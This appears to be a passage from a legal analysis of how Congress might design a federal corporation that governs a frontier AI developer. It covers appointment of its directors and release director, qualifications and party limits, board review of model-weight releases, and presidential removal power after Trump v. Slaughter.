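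Under the second design, the board appoints the release director, and a Senate-confirmed official can review each decision. This adds a step to every contested release, but it gives the director the most freedom to make the technical judgment. The director can decide without instructions, as patent judges do, and a superior who disagrees has to overrule the decision openly. How far Congress could also protect the director from dismissal is a separate question.

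The main weakness is that the reviewer may not be competent to judge a model. In 1790 Congress gave the job of granting patents to three members of President Washington's cabinet, including Thomas Jefferson, who was an inventor. Jefferson admitted that lack of time had obliged him to give "undue & uninformed opinions on rights often valuable", and Congress abandoned the arrangement in 1793. Directors who review frontier models between other duties would need their own technical staff to do better.

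The third design has no formal review and relies on a confirmed official's power to dismiss the release director at will. It is the fastest, because a release needs one signature and the board can fill a vacancy itself. It also gives the director the least independence. The Court has said that an officer's wish to avoid removal creates a "here-and-now subservience", and a release director who expected to be fired over a delay might approve a model that needed more testing. The record would not show that pressure from above had changed the decision.

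The third design is also the least secure legally. The historical practice described in *Braidwood* supports it, but the Court there could also rely on a review power. The power to dismiss was more useful in that case too, because the secretary had at least a year to use it, whereas a model can reach millions of people within hours. If Congress chose this design, it would need to add a waiting period before each release, and then it might as well let the board block the release directly.

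The second design seems the best of the three for most releases, and the Senate-confirmed board is already in place to review them. Congress could let one board member act for the board in urgent cases, since the Patent Office Director reviews patent decisions alone. It could also shorten the delay, because a year would make no sense for models that competitors overtake within months. The Court has not said how short the interval can be, but a few days may be enough if the reviewer has the test results from the start.

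### A review power that nobody uses

Under the Court's reasoning, the release director would be an inferior officer even if the board never used its power to block releases. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Arthrex* that the Patent Office Director "need not review every decision" and needs only the discretion to do so, and the Court repeated the point in *Braidwood*. A superior who could have stopped a decision is responsible for letting it stand. Justice Gorsuch observed in *Arthrex* that a Director and a President may often be happy to avoid responsibility for such decisions. Even an unused review power prevents them from doing so.

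The superior must have a real opportunity to use the power, though. If a board learned of a release from the news, or received the safety results an hour beforehand, it could not meaningfully review the decision, and a challenger could argue that the release director was making final decisions. No court has had to rule on review that exists in law but comes too late to matter. The release of weights is the obvious case in which the argument could arise.

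Congress could limit the board's review without eliminating it. In *Edmond*, the higher military court could not reweigh the facts if some competent evidence supported them, and the Supreme Court accepted that limit. A charter might likewise require the board to accept the release director's findings about what a model can do, if the test evidence supports them, but let the board decide whether the risk is worth taking. That would protect the part of the decision that most needs expertise. This design is less certain to be upheld than full review, because in *Edmond* a superior could also remove the judges without cause.

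Releasing a model's weights cannot be reversed, so the board's silence should not count as approval. The health department already has a suitable rule for its vaccine committee, whose recommendations do not take effect for insurance purposes until the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts them. A rule that no weights leave the corporation until the board votes to release them would work the same way, and would leave a record of who voted for release.

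## How far can Congress choose the people in charge?

If Congress gave seven directors control of a frontier developer, it could influence who they were through Senate confirmation and through the job requirements it wrote into the charter. It could not fill the jobs itself, and courts have rejected most of the indirect ways of doing so.

### Appointment and removal by Congress

The main authority is *Buckley v. Valeo*, the campaign finance case behind the phrase "significant authority". The Federal Election Commission had six voting members. The President, the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate each chose two, and both chambers had to confirm all six. The justices held that the Speaker and the president pro tempore could not appoint officers, because neither was the President, a court or the head of a department. The President's two choices also failed to comply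 with the Appointments Clause, because the House had voted on them and the clause gives that role to the Senate alone. A charter that required the House to confirm the directors of the Federal AI Corporation would have the same defect.

Congress cannot keep the power to dismiss officers either, except by impeachment. *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency. A 1985 law required this official to calculate the spending cuts needed to meet yearly deficit targets, and the President then had to order those cuts. The President appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent, but Congress could dismiss the Comptroller General by joint resolution for causes such as inefficiency. Although Congress had never used this power, the Court held that merely having it made the Comptroller General answerable to Congress, which therefore could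 not give the office executive work. Justice White pointed out in dissent that Congress could hardly act alone, since a joint resolution needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto, but the majority still found the threat sufficient. On this reasoning, the Comptroller General could audit the corporation's safety tests but could not approve a release.

Congress next tried a veto when it transferred Washington's two airports to a regional authority in 1986. It required a review board of nine members of Congress, supposedly serving as individuals who used the airports, with power to block the authority's major decisions. In *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), the Court struck down the arrangement without deciding whether the board's power was executive or legislative. Members of Congress could not exercise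 executive power, and Congress could exercise legislative power only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the President. A panel of senators with a veto over the release of model weights would fail for the same reasons, even if the senators were experts.

Giving congressional officers even non-voting seats on the corporation's board would be legally risky. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House used to be non-voting members of the Federal Election Commission. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that their presence was unconstitutional, reasoning that Congress would not have put them there unless it expected them to have some influence. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it on a procedural point, so the ruling binds only courts in the D.C. Circuit, where most disputes over a federal corporation would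 probably end up. Congress could demand briefings and documents from the corporation instead of sending observers to its board meetings.

In a memorandum to the government's general counsels, the Office of Legal Counsel (1996) listed an "anti-aggrandizement principle" separately from the Appointments Clause. Under this principle, Congress may not enlarge its own power at the expense of the other branches. The principle covers cases in which the person Congress chooses is not an officer.

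### Voting the government's shares

That distinction matters most if the government buys into an AI company instead of chartering one. The leading case is *Springer v. Government of the Philippine Islands* (1928), which the Supreme Court decided when the islands were an American territory. The Philippine government owned nearly all the stock of the National Coal Company and 97,332 of the 100,000 shares in the Philippine National Bank. The legislature gave the power to vote those shares to three people: the Governor-General, the president of the senate and the speaker of the house. The Governor-General had previously voted the bank's shares alone.

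The two legislators, who could always outvote the Governor-General, chose directors for both companies. The Governor-General considered the laws invalid and took no part in the elections. The legislature had made similar arrangements at four other companies, in petroleum, cement, iron and general development, which looked to the Court like a systematic plan to take control of state enterprise. The Philippine government sued to oust the directors and won.

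The Court based its ruling on the Organic Act of 1916, the statute under which Congress governed the islands, rather than on the Appointments Clause or directly on the Constitution. Justice Sutherland compared the Act to a state constitution. From its division of power among three branches, he drew a general rule that a legislature cannot exercise executive power unless the governing law expressly allows it or the power is incidental to lawmaking. Choosing a company's managers was neither making law nor deciding cases, so he concluded that it must be executive. His second ground was specific to the islands. The Act placed all executive functions, including the power to vote the shares, under the Governor-General or in departments that the Governor-General supervised. The Court left open whether the legislature could have given the votes to the head of a department.

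The directors' lawyers had a good argument that managing public property is a legislative matter, since the US Constitution gives Congress power over federal property. Sutherland answered that a legislature must deal with property "by making rules, and not by executing them." He was willing to assume that voting the shares was only an act of ownership, but thought this made no difference.

Justice Holmes, in a dissent joined by Justice Brandeis, argued that a privately owned coal company performs no function of government and does not start to do so when the government buys its stock. The legislature could therefore arrange the voting of that stock as it liked. He also cited the Smithsonian Institution, which Congress had founded with legislators on its governing board. The majority replied that such cases were few and peculiar, and that Congress had never let its members vote the shares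 of a company with stock. Justice McReynolds, in a separate dissent, thought the Organic Act's clause on executive functions might have been enough to decide the case, and warned that the reason for the clause did not apply to the federal government.

The main obstacle McReynolds identified to applying *Springer* to an American AI company is smaller now. In *Buckley*, a case about the Constitution itself, the justices relied on Sutherland's general rule. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court read Article II as placing the whole executive power in the President, which has much the same effect as the Organic Act's clause. A court today would very probably apply the rule to federal shares.

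*Springer*'s reasoning concerns who manages government property, so it should apply whether the government owns 97 percent of a company, 10 percent, or a single golden share. Under that reasoning, Congress could not choose a director named under a golden share, even though that director is probably not an officer.

Holmes's view survives for chartered bodies without executive power. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court counted Georgetown University and the Boy Scouts among them. Congress might be able to put legislators on the board of an AI institute that only studied models and published its findings, as it did with the Smithsonian. Putting legislators on the board of a Treasury-owned company that sold frontier models would be much harder to defend.

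Congress can still pass a law that sets in advance how an executive official must vote the shares. It could require the Treasury to vote against any sale to a foreign buyer, to vote for a yearly outside safety audit, or not to vote at all.

### Senate consent and extra duties

Senate confirmation is the strongest tool Congress has. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Congress may require it even for inferior officers. The charter could therefore require it for the chief executive as well as the directors. This requirement may also influence whom the President picks, since the Senate can reject a nominee.

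The Senate can only refuse the President's nominees, however. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court wrote that the Senate decides whether to confirm the people the President would prefer to work with, but neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle him with those with whom he cannot work."

Members of Congress cannot take the jobs themselves. Article I bars anyone who holds a federal office from sitting in Congress. It also bars members from being appointed to any civil office that Congress created during their elected term until that term ends. For example, a senator who voted to create the Federal AI Corporation could not resign the next month to become one of its directors.

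Congress can also give new duties to people who already hold federal office. In *Shoemaker v. United States* (1893), landowners objected to the commission that was acquiring land for Rock Creek Park in Washington. The President had appointed three of its members, but Congress had assigned two other seats to the holders of existing offices, the Army's Chief of Engineers and the engineer on the District's governing board. The Court upheld the commission, reasoning that Congress may add to the duties of an existing office without a new appointment and that these duties were germane, or closely related, to the old ones. *Springer* did not rule out this practice when the extra duties go to someone the executive appointed.

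In *Weiss v. United States* (1994), the Court held that military officers could serve as judges without a second appointment, because the President had already appointed them as officers with the Senate's consent. The Court distinguished *Shoemaker*, where Congress had assigned duties to particular offices with one holder each and might have been using those duties to choose the person. In *Weiss*, Congress had not singled anyone out. A court would therefore look harder at a charter that gave a board seat to one named office than at one that drew on a whole class of officials.

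The energy secretary would be a safe choice for such a seat, because the Energy Department already oversees laboratories that plan to build foundation models. The agriculture secretary would be harder to justify. The duties must also suit the way the official was appointed, so an official appointed by a department head could not take a seat that required Senate confirmation. Congress also could not reserve a seat for "the chief executive of the seized company", because the holder of that private job has not been appointed to any federal office.

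### Naming one person

If the charter named the seized company's chief scientist as the first release director, that would be an appointment by Congress under *Buckley*. The President's signature on the charter would not make the appointment valid, because signing a bill is not the same as choosing a nominee. The President might dislike the scientist but sign because the rest of the bill is needed.

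Presidents have objected even to bills that only authorize an appointment. In 1884 Congress passed a bill that authorized the President to restore Fitz-John Porter, a Union general dismissed by a court-martial, to the army. President Arthur vetoed it, partly because it would create an office that only one person could fill. He argued that Congress could not require a President to appoint someone it had selected. Two years later Congress passed a similar bill, and President Cleveland signed it and appointed Porter. Cleveland evidently read the law as permitting the appointment rather than requiring it, and a court would probably accept a law of that kind more readily.

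Congress took a more careful route in 2011, when it wanted to keep Robert Mueller as FBI director beyond the ten-year limit. Justice Department lawyers had advised that a statute could extend his term. Congress instead created a new two-year term, President Obama nominated Mueller to it, and the Senate confirmed him. An AI charter could do the same for a scientist everyone wanted by creating the office, setting qualifications that several people meet, and leaving the President to nominate the scientist for Senate confirmation.

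### How narrow can qualifications be?

Congress has set qualifications for federal officers since 1789, when it required the Attorney General to be learned in the law. The limits of this power are unsettled. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress may set "reasonable and relevant" qualifications, provided they do not narrow the field so far that Congress is in effect choosing the officer. The case was about removal, so the remark did not bind later courts. Justice Brandeis, in dissent, listed many statutes that limited the President's choice by residence, profession, age, party and sobriety. Some limited him to a few candidates proposed by others.

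Justice Kennedy, joined by two colleagues, took a much stricter view in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). The challengers wanted to apply a law on advisory committees to the American Bar Association's reviews of possible judges. Kennedy thought this would interfere with the President's power to nominate. He wrote that the Constitution gives that power to the President alone and that Congress has no part in choosing the nominee. If courts took this literally, they would have trouble upholding any statutory qualification for a principal officer. The practice of the First Congress counts heavily against so strict a reading, especially now that *Slaughter* has given early practice so much weight in removal law.

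Executive branch lawyers have generally accepted in principle that Congress can set qualifications for office, but they have objected to particular ones. In 1995 Congress barred anyone who had represented a foreign government in a trade dispute with the United States from serving as trade representative. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded the next year that the ban was unconstitutional, partly because the trade representative negotiates with other countries on the President's behalf. After the Federal Emergency Management Agency handled Hurricane Katrina badly under a director with little background in disasters, Congress required the agency's head to have emergency-management knowledge and five years of executive experience. President George W. Bush objected in 2006 that this excluded many of the best-qualified people.

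Each qualification in an AI charter would need its own defense:

- **Technical expertise.** A rule that the release director must have substantial experience in evaluating AI systems resembles the emergency-management rule and should survive. The law on the US Postal Service's governors, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Postal Service Board of Governors* describes, also suggests a gentler design. It requires at least four of them to have shown that they can manage organizations with 50,000 or more employees, and leaves the other seats open.
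- **Security clearance.** This does little to restrict the President, who controls the officials who grant clearances. It would become a problem if Congress gave the decision to a committee of its own members.
- **No shares in AI companies.** The First Congress prohibited Treasury officials from engaging in trade, and later laws keep communications commissioners out of the businesses they regulate. Nominees can usually comply by selling. A ban on anyone who had ever held such shares would be much more vulnerable, because nobody can change their past and most experienced candidates would fail the test.

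These rules also need to be tested together. Suppose 1,000 people have led serious work on frontier models, 200 of them would sell their shares, and half of those could obtain a clearance. That would leave the President 100 candidates, some of whom might not want a government salary or support the administration. If Congress also required ten years' experience at the seized company, perhaps three would remain. Each condition might look reasonable on its own, but Taft's objection would apply to the combination.

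Congress has more freedom with inferior officers because it decides who appoints them. A court would probably accept stricter technical requirements for a release director appointed by the board than for the board's members.

### Lists of nominees

Under Sanders's wealth-fund bill, Congress would give the President a list of nominees, as it already does for Comptroller General. A commission of congressional leaders recommends at least three people for that post, and the President can ask for more. But the Comptroller General works largely for Congress, so the example is weak support for a list that controls who votes half the shares in every large AI company. *Buckley* forbids Congress to appoint officers, and a short binding list comes close to appointing them.

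A list from an outside body, such as the National Academy of Sciences, avoids the concern about Congress enlarging its own power but still limits the President. In *Slaughter* the Supreme Court quoted with approval Representative Fisher Ames, who argued in 1789 that a President "must have a choice in selecting his assistants". A President limited to three names from a private academy hardly has such a choice, but one who could reject the list and nominate someone else would keep it in full. Presidents have often signed laws that call for lists and announced that they would treat the names as advice.

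A duty to consult is safer, though the President can easily ignore it. The President must consult the four party leaders in Congress before nominating postal governors. In a July 2026 letter, the ranking Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) objected that the White House had nominated people from only one party without consulting the minority, and asked the chairman to hold the nominees back. The letter did not force the President to start again.

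### Party limits after *Slaughter*

Many commissions limit how many members can belong to one party, as the example charter does by allowing at most four of its seven directors from the same party. *Slaughter* did not strike such limits down. The opinion mentions partisan balance only in a list of questions about *Humphrey's Executor* that lower courts had been unable to answer.

Before the decision, Sharfman and Morgan's *The President Is Not Required to Appoint Officers of the Opposing Party* argued that the rule would fall with removal protection, because if Congress cannot limit whom the President dismisses, it cannot limit by party whom the President appoints. Spitalnick's *Constitutional Institutional Equilibrium* replied that the two powers differ because the Constitution expressly shares appointments with the Senate and Congress has always defined the qualifications for offices it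 creates. It added that a party limit leaves the President free to carry out a policy program.

*Slaughter* adopted the view of removal that Sharfman and Morgan had predicted, but it does not automatically follow that limits on appointees' party membership are unconstitutional too. A President who can dismiss any director at will has less need for protection from unwelcome appointees. However, a party limit has less to do with ability than a requirement for legal training or a medical license does, and it was meant to ensure that some directors disagree with the President. If a case squarely raises the issue, this majority seems more likely to strike down the limit than uphold it.

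Such a case may be slow to come. Sharfman and Morgan thought that hardly anyone would have standing, the right to bring a suit, because no individual is entitled to a nomination and a regulated company could hardly prove that a mixed commission would have treated it differently. The D.C. Circuit's 1993 ruling on the election commission partly supports them. The judges declined to rule on the NRA fund's challenge to the commission's party limit because they could not tell whether the limit had changed any President's choices, but they did hear the fund's objection to the two congressional officials. A company denied a license by a director seated in breach of the limit might therefore get further than Sharfman and Morgan expected, since it would be challenging that director's right to sit. No court appears to have ruled on a party limit since *Slaughter*.

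Presidents can defeat the purpose of a party-balance limit without breaking it. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that nothing now prevents a President from removing the other party's members from the Federal Trade Commission and leaving their seats vacant. Less than two weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling, President Trump ousted members of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission, which had resisted his push to require proof of citizenship from new voters, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Donald Trump ousts election commission members* (2026).

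Even without removals, a president can have considerable room to choose a board's members under a limit on how many may come from one party. *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* (Heckman and Wagner, 2026) reported that the law allows up to five Postal Service governors from one party and that the administration had nominated only Republicans. The board then had one Republican, two Democrats and an independent. Confirming all four nominees would bring the Republicans to the limit of five.

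The sharpest argument over wording concerns the Federal Communications Commission, whose statute limits each party to the smallest number of commissioners that makes a majority of the "full membership". According to *Wyden Warns an All-Republican FCC Could Violate Federal Law* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026), Congress chose this formula over a fixed number in 1982, so the limit must shrink when seats are empty. Under that reading, only two of three commissioners could be Republicans. Wyden feared that Trump would get a third Republican confirmed, dismiss the last Democrat and run the agency with three Republicans, which is enough for a quorum. In November the Senate Commerce Committee advanced the third Republican while Democrats boycotted the vote (Jacobson, 2026, *GOP Moves Thumann Severs FCC Pick Without Democrats*).

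Wyden's history is useful, but "full membership" reads more naturally as all five seats, which would permit three Republicans at any time. In practice, the check has been the Senate's custom of pairing nominees from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026) records that Senator Jacky Rosen would support a Republican nominee in 2025 only if a Democrat received a floor vote alongside. The custom works only while the majority needs the minority's votes or chooses to respect it.

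The Federal AI Corporation's limit has the same weakness. A President could fire the three directors from outside the majority party, leave their seats empty, and keep four loyal directors without violating the charter. Congress could instead bar any party from holding more than a bare majority of the filled seats. A board of four could then include at most three members of one party, so the dismissals would make the board's composition unlawful. But a rule that disables the board whenever the President fires the minority would in effect restrict those firings, and a court that took *Slaughter* seriously could strike it down for that reason.

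## Can an AI commission be independent of the President?

Congress has often made agencies more independent of the White House by giving them several heads whom the President can dismiss only for cause. The Federal AI Corporation's charter follows that pattern. The reasoning of *Slaughter* rules out this protection from removal for any commission that exercises executive power. Whether a board that only builds and sells AI models exercises that power is less clear and depends partly on the earlier cases.

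### From 1789 to 1958

When the First Congress created the Department of Foreign Affairs in 1789, it had to decide who could dismiss the department's head. Some representatives thought the Senate had to consent, because it consented to the appointment. Others thought Congress could give the power to anyone it chose. James Madison and his allies thought the Constitution had already given it to the President. They persuaded the House to delete wording that made the secretary "removable by the President", which might have suggested that Congress was granting the power. The final law mentioned removal only in a provision for the custody of the department's papers if the President removed the secretary. Lawyers call the episode the Decision of 1789, and they still dispute what Congress decided.

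The Supreme Court first fully addressed the President's removal power in *Myers v. United States* (1926). An 1876 statute required the Senate's consent before the President could dismiss a postmaster. President Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without asking the Senate, and Myers sued for his pay. Chief Justice Taft, a former President, ruled against him. Taft reasoned that a President cannot carry out the laws alone, so he must be able to choose assistants and remove "those for whom he can not continue to be responsible." Taft relied heavily on the First Congress's decision in 1789 and on the next 74 years, in which he found no law that contradicted it. His reasoning covered executive officers in general, although the statute only required the Senate's consent.

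Nine years later, the Court ruled unanimously against President Franklin Roosevelt in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). William Humphrey was a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who had publicly called his own agency an instrument of oppression. Roosevelt wanted someone friendlier to the New Deal and fired him two years into a seven-year term, without alleging any of the causes for removal listed in the statute. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

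Justice Sutherland, who had written *Springer* seven years earlier, limited *Myers* to "purely executive" officers such as postmasters. The FTC, he wrote, was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", because it helped Congress by investigating industries and reporting on them, and helped courts by recommending remedies in antitrust suits. He added that nobody who holds a job at another person's pleasure can be relied on to resist that person's wishes. Within weeks, the House responded to the ruling by adding the same protection to its bill for the National Labor Relations Board.

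*Wiener v. United States* (1958) went further by protecting a member of a commission whose statute did not mention removal. The War Claims Commission compensated prisoners of war, internees and religious organizations for injuries and losses in the Second World War, and no other official or court could review its awards. President Eisenhower dismissed one of its members because he wanted his own appointees. The Court inferred from the commission's work that Congress had wanted its members to decide claims on their merits, without fear of dismissal.

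### Agencies with a single head

By 1988 the Court had abandoned Sutherland's labels. In *Morrison*, the independent counsel case, it conceded that the FTC of 1935 had exercised at least some executive power, but it still allowed Congress to protect the counsel from removal at will. The Court began to narrow *Humphrey's Executor* in earnest in 2010, when it ruled on the accounting oversight board.

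In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the President must be able to dismiss the bureau's director at will. The director led the bureau alone for a five-year term, could make binding rules under 19 federal statutes, and had been removable only for cause. The Court treated protection from removal as an exception, available only to certain multimember commissions and to inferior officers with limited duties. Justice Elena Kagan objected that the ruling committed the country to "a static version of governance, incapable of responding to new conditions". Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues suggested that Congress could fix the problem by making the bureau a commission. A lawyer designing an AI regulator in 2020 would therefore have recommended a commission instead of a single director.

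A year later, in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Court applied the same rule to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It called *Seila Law* "all but dispositive" and ruled out even "modest restrictions" on dismissing an agency's only head. The agency had been running both companies as their conservator since the 2008 financial crisis, so *Collins* is the closest of these cases to the situation of a seized AI developer. The agency's defender argued that a conservator acts as a private party, but the Court answered that this conservator's powers came from a special statute, which the agency had to interpret and carry out.

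### *Trump v. Slaughter*

President Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018. In March 2025 he fired her and Alvaro Bedoya, the other remaining Democrat, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The lower courts followed *Humphrey's Executor* and sided with Slaughter, but the Supreme Court reversed 6–3.

Roberts started from Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in a single President. The framers had seen state governors who could act only with a council's consent, and they chose a different model. Officers exist to assist the President, so in his view the President must be able to dismiss them. He read the Decision of 1789 as confirming this. By 2026, he wrote, all that remained of *Humphrey's Executor* was the observation that an agency with no executive power might fall outside the rule, and the Court overruled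 anything beyond that.

The Court then applied three markers of executive power to the FTC:

- **Binding rules.** The FTC decides what counts as an "unfair or deceptive" practice, and what documents companies must hand over before a merger.
- **In-house adjudication.** It investigates businesses, rules on whether they broke the law, and can make them obey its orders, on pain of penalties, before a court has heard the case.
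- **Lawsuits for the United States.** It chooses whom to sue and what to ask for. In 2025 it obtained a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon.

Roberts called each of these powers executive, so a commission with only one of them probably could not be independent of the President either. He also gave a broader definition: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power."

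Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years in designing agencies. Roberts replied that this reliance was the problem, because Congress had used the case to take influence from the President. He cited a 2001 article in which Kagan, then an academic, said that insulating agencies from the President tends to strengthen Congress's hold on them. Roberts wrote that no branch can gain another's power merely by keeping it for a long time. In 1983 the Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress overrule executive decisions without passing a new law, even though nearly 300 statutory provisions had used it.

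### The argument for accountability

The majority argues that the public must be able to tell who is responsible. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that when several people share executive power, each can blame the others and voters cannot tell whom to punish. Suppose the corporation's seven directors vote four to three to release a model, and criminals use it to disable a hospital network. The four who voted for release might blame the safety staff. Voters did not elect the directors, and the President could fairly disclaim the decision unless the President had the power to dismiss them at will.

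An election could also change less than voters expected. A candidate might win after promising stricter AI safety rules, then face directors who opposed those rules and had years left to serve. President Grant made a similar complaint about the laws Congress passed after the Civil War to restrict removals: "What faith can an Executive put in officials forced upon him?"

Roberts also thought that Slaughter's proposed test, which asked whether Congress had acted reasonably in restricting removal, set no workable limit. Under it, he said, Congress could take the Environmental Protection Agency, the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department out of the President's control. Congress could presumably do the same with a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

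### The dissent and the critics

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, began by noting that the Constitution says nothing about removal except through impeachment, which it assigns to Congress. Congress also creates the offices and may pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for running the government. She argued that the President's duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" does not imply a power to dismiss people for following the law. She added that having a single President does not settle the matter, because even Hamilton, the leading advocate of a single executive, wrote that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. Roberts countered that by "displace" Hamilton might have meant "replace", and that Hamilton later described removal as part of the President's power.

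Sotomayor's strongest historical argument is that the House in 1789 was debating whether the Senate should have a part in removals, and no version of the bill would have barred Congress from limiting the grounds for removal. Even Saikrishna Prakash, a scholar broadly sympathetic to the majority's view, concluded in 2006 that the First Congress had not settled whether Congress could limit them. Roberts answered that the two questions are the same, because Congress cannot restrict a power that the Constitution gives to the President. Madison did say in the debate that the legislature had no right to "diminish or modify" the executive power. But the House adopted vague wording that representatives with narrower views could also accept, so Sotomayor has the better reading of what it decided.

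Early practice was mixed too. In 1790 Congress put the Vice President and the Chief Justice, neither of whom the President could remove from their main office, on a commission with three cabinet members to manage the national debt. Roberts thought the President could still have excluded them from the commission, but Sotomayor found no evidence that any President had tried. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the model for later independent agencies, and more than a dozen Presidents accepted similar bodies afterward. Sotomayor also noted that four justices from the *Myers* majority were still on the Court when it decided *Humphrey's Executor* unanimously. They evidently did not think *Myers* prevented Congress from requiring cause for removal.

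Sotomayor denied that commissions had escaped presidential control. The President usually chose the chair and influenced the budget, and the FTC's priorities changed markedly from one administration to the next. Protection from removal only stopped the President from having complete control. In her view, accountability also has to be weighed against stability and impartiality, and Congress is better placed than judges to do that weighing.

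The dissent predicted "chaos" because the majority did not explain the limits of its rule. If in-house adjudication is executive power, it is unclear why Roberts left the Tax Court for a later case. Lower officials also exercise some executive power, but the Court did not decide whether Congress may protect them from removal. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court accepted removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors on historical grounds.

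Law professor Peter Shane makes a related criticism in *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (The Regulatory Review). He reads the two cases together as giving the President control of all executive power unless Congress intruded on it early enough in American history to satisfy the justices. He also blames the Court for the lower-court confusion it complained of, because it had been narrowing *Humphrey's Executor* since 2010. Chemerinsky (2026), in *A President Unbound*, disputes that FTC commissioners exercise the President's power rather than authority Congress created under its own powers. He considers *Wiener* and *Morrison* effectively overruled, which goes further than Roberts did.

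The warning about disorder has some support from a neutral observer, the Congressional Research Service, which wrote on July 2, 2026 that the removal provisions of dozens of agencies appeared to be "on precarious legal footing". But the dissent's historical arguments are of little practical use to anyone drafting an AI charter, because lower courts have to follow the majority.

### Gorsuch's warning

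Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about the power it would give the President. Congress gave commissions broad powers to write rules and judge cases, possibly because it believed that no President would control them. After *Slaughter*, the commissions keep those powers under the President's control. Gorsuch also thought that control of several agencies together was more dangerous than control of each one separately. A company out of favor might survive an investigation by one agency, then face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution based on a third agency's regulations.

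Licensing AI developers would give a President who controlled the licensing body a powerful threat. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, it had to rely on a statute whose reach lawyers disputed. If Anthropic had needed a license from the Federal AI Corporation to build frontier models, a President who controlled the corporation could have told its board to review that license, which would have put the whole business at risk.

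Such a power is hard to take back. Congress can grant it by a simple majority, but a President who wants to keep it will veto any repeal, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Unlike the older statutes, an AI charter is not yet law, so Congress could write it so that the licensing power expires every few years. A President who wanted to keep the power would then need Congress's agreement each time.

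Gorsuch preferred to rely on the courts to enforce the rule that Congress must make the laws itself, and to demand clear authorization when an agency claims an extraordinary power. One of his examples of a broad grant was the Federal Communications Commission's authority to license broadcasters according to "public convenience, interest, or necessity". A charter that let the corporation license AI developers "in the public interest" would invite the same objection. Congress would do better to specify what a developer must prove to get a license.

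### The board of the Federal AI Corporation

*Slaughter* applies to the corporation's directors because the corporation has licensing power, especially if they could also sue companies that built models without permission. A court would almost certainly refuse to enforce the directors' for-cause protection, and the President could then dismiss all seven without cause.

Congress could move licensing to a separate agency, whose heads the President could then remove at will. That would leave open whether Congress could restrict the President's power to remove the directors of a corporation that only trained models and sold access to them.

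The argument for independence starts from Roberts's phrase "against private parties". A company that sells a model does not act against anyone, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy from a rival. Such a corporation would make no binding rules, decide no cases and bring no enforcement suits. Roberts acknowledged that some offices Congress creates carry no executive power, and he declined to define the limits of that power. Justice Holmes took a similar view of the government-owned coal company in *Springer*.

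The counterargument is that Roberts's sentence describes one way of exercising executive power, not the only way. He also quoted an earlier ruling that interpreting a law to carry out Congress's instructions is "the very essence" of executing it. Directors whose charter required them to develop safe AI for the public benefit would be interpreting the law in this way whenever they decided how much testing was enough. *Collins* rejected a similar claim that an agency running two companies was acting as a private party.

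*Myers*, which concerned the removal of a postmaster, may be the most awkward case for the corporation's defenders. A postmaster ran a local office that sold postage and delivered letters, and did not write rules for an industry, yet Slaughter's own lawyer agreed that the President could dismiss one at will. It would be odd if the President could fire the manager of a post office but not the directors of a government company whose models the armed forces might use.

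The argument against protection seems stronger, especially if the corporation spends large amounts of public money or supplies the military. According to the Congressional Research Service's July analysis, the Court left the limits of executive power undefined, so Congress could still try to provide protection. An institute that only tested models and reported its findings to Congress would have a better chance, because Roberts accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions. It could warn the public about a model but could not make the final decision on its release.

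### What a commission still offers

Before 2026, Congress could choose between presidential control and commission control. A department under one secretary could act quickly and coordinate its releases with defense and foreign policy, and voters knew whom to blame. But the President could fire a secretary the same day for refusing to approve an unsafe model. A commission was slower and made responsibility harder to trace, but its members could refuse a President and stay in office. They also provided continuity, which would matter to a developer whose training runs and construction projects take years.

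*Slaughter* removed most of that contrast. The law firm Gibson Dunn expected sharper policy swings between administrations in its client note *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). For AI developers, that could mean new licensing conditions after each change of President.

| Feature of the charter | Before *Slaughter* | Now |
|---|---|---|
| For-cause protection | Directors could refuse the President and keep their seats | Almost certainly void while the board licenses rivals |
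| Staggered terms | A new President had to wait until the fourth year to name a majority | The President can create vacancies at once, but needs the Senate to fill them with full members |
| Several directors | The President had to persuade a majority | The President can dismiss those who disagree |
| Published dissents | Directors could criticize a decision without risking their jobs | A dissent may cost its author the job |

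A board is still useful even if the President can dismiss its members. Seven directors can bring a wider range of expertise than one secretary, and a proposal has to withstand their questions before the board adopts it. A President who wants a reluctant board to approve a model must either persuade four directors or publicly dismiss some of the board. Dismissals take little effort, but they attract attention, and the Senate can ask about them when it considers the replacements.

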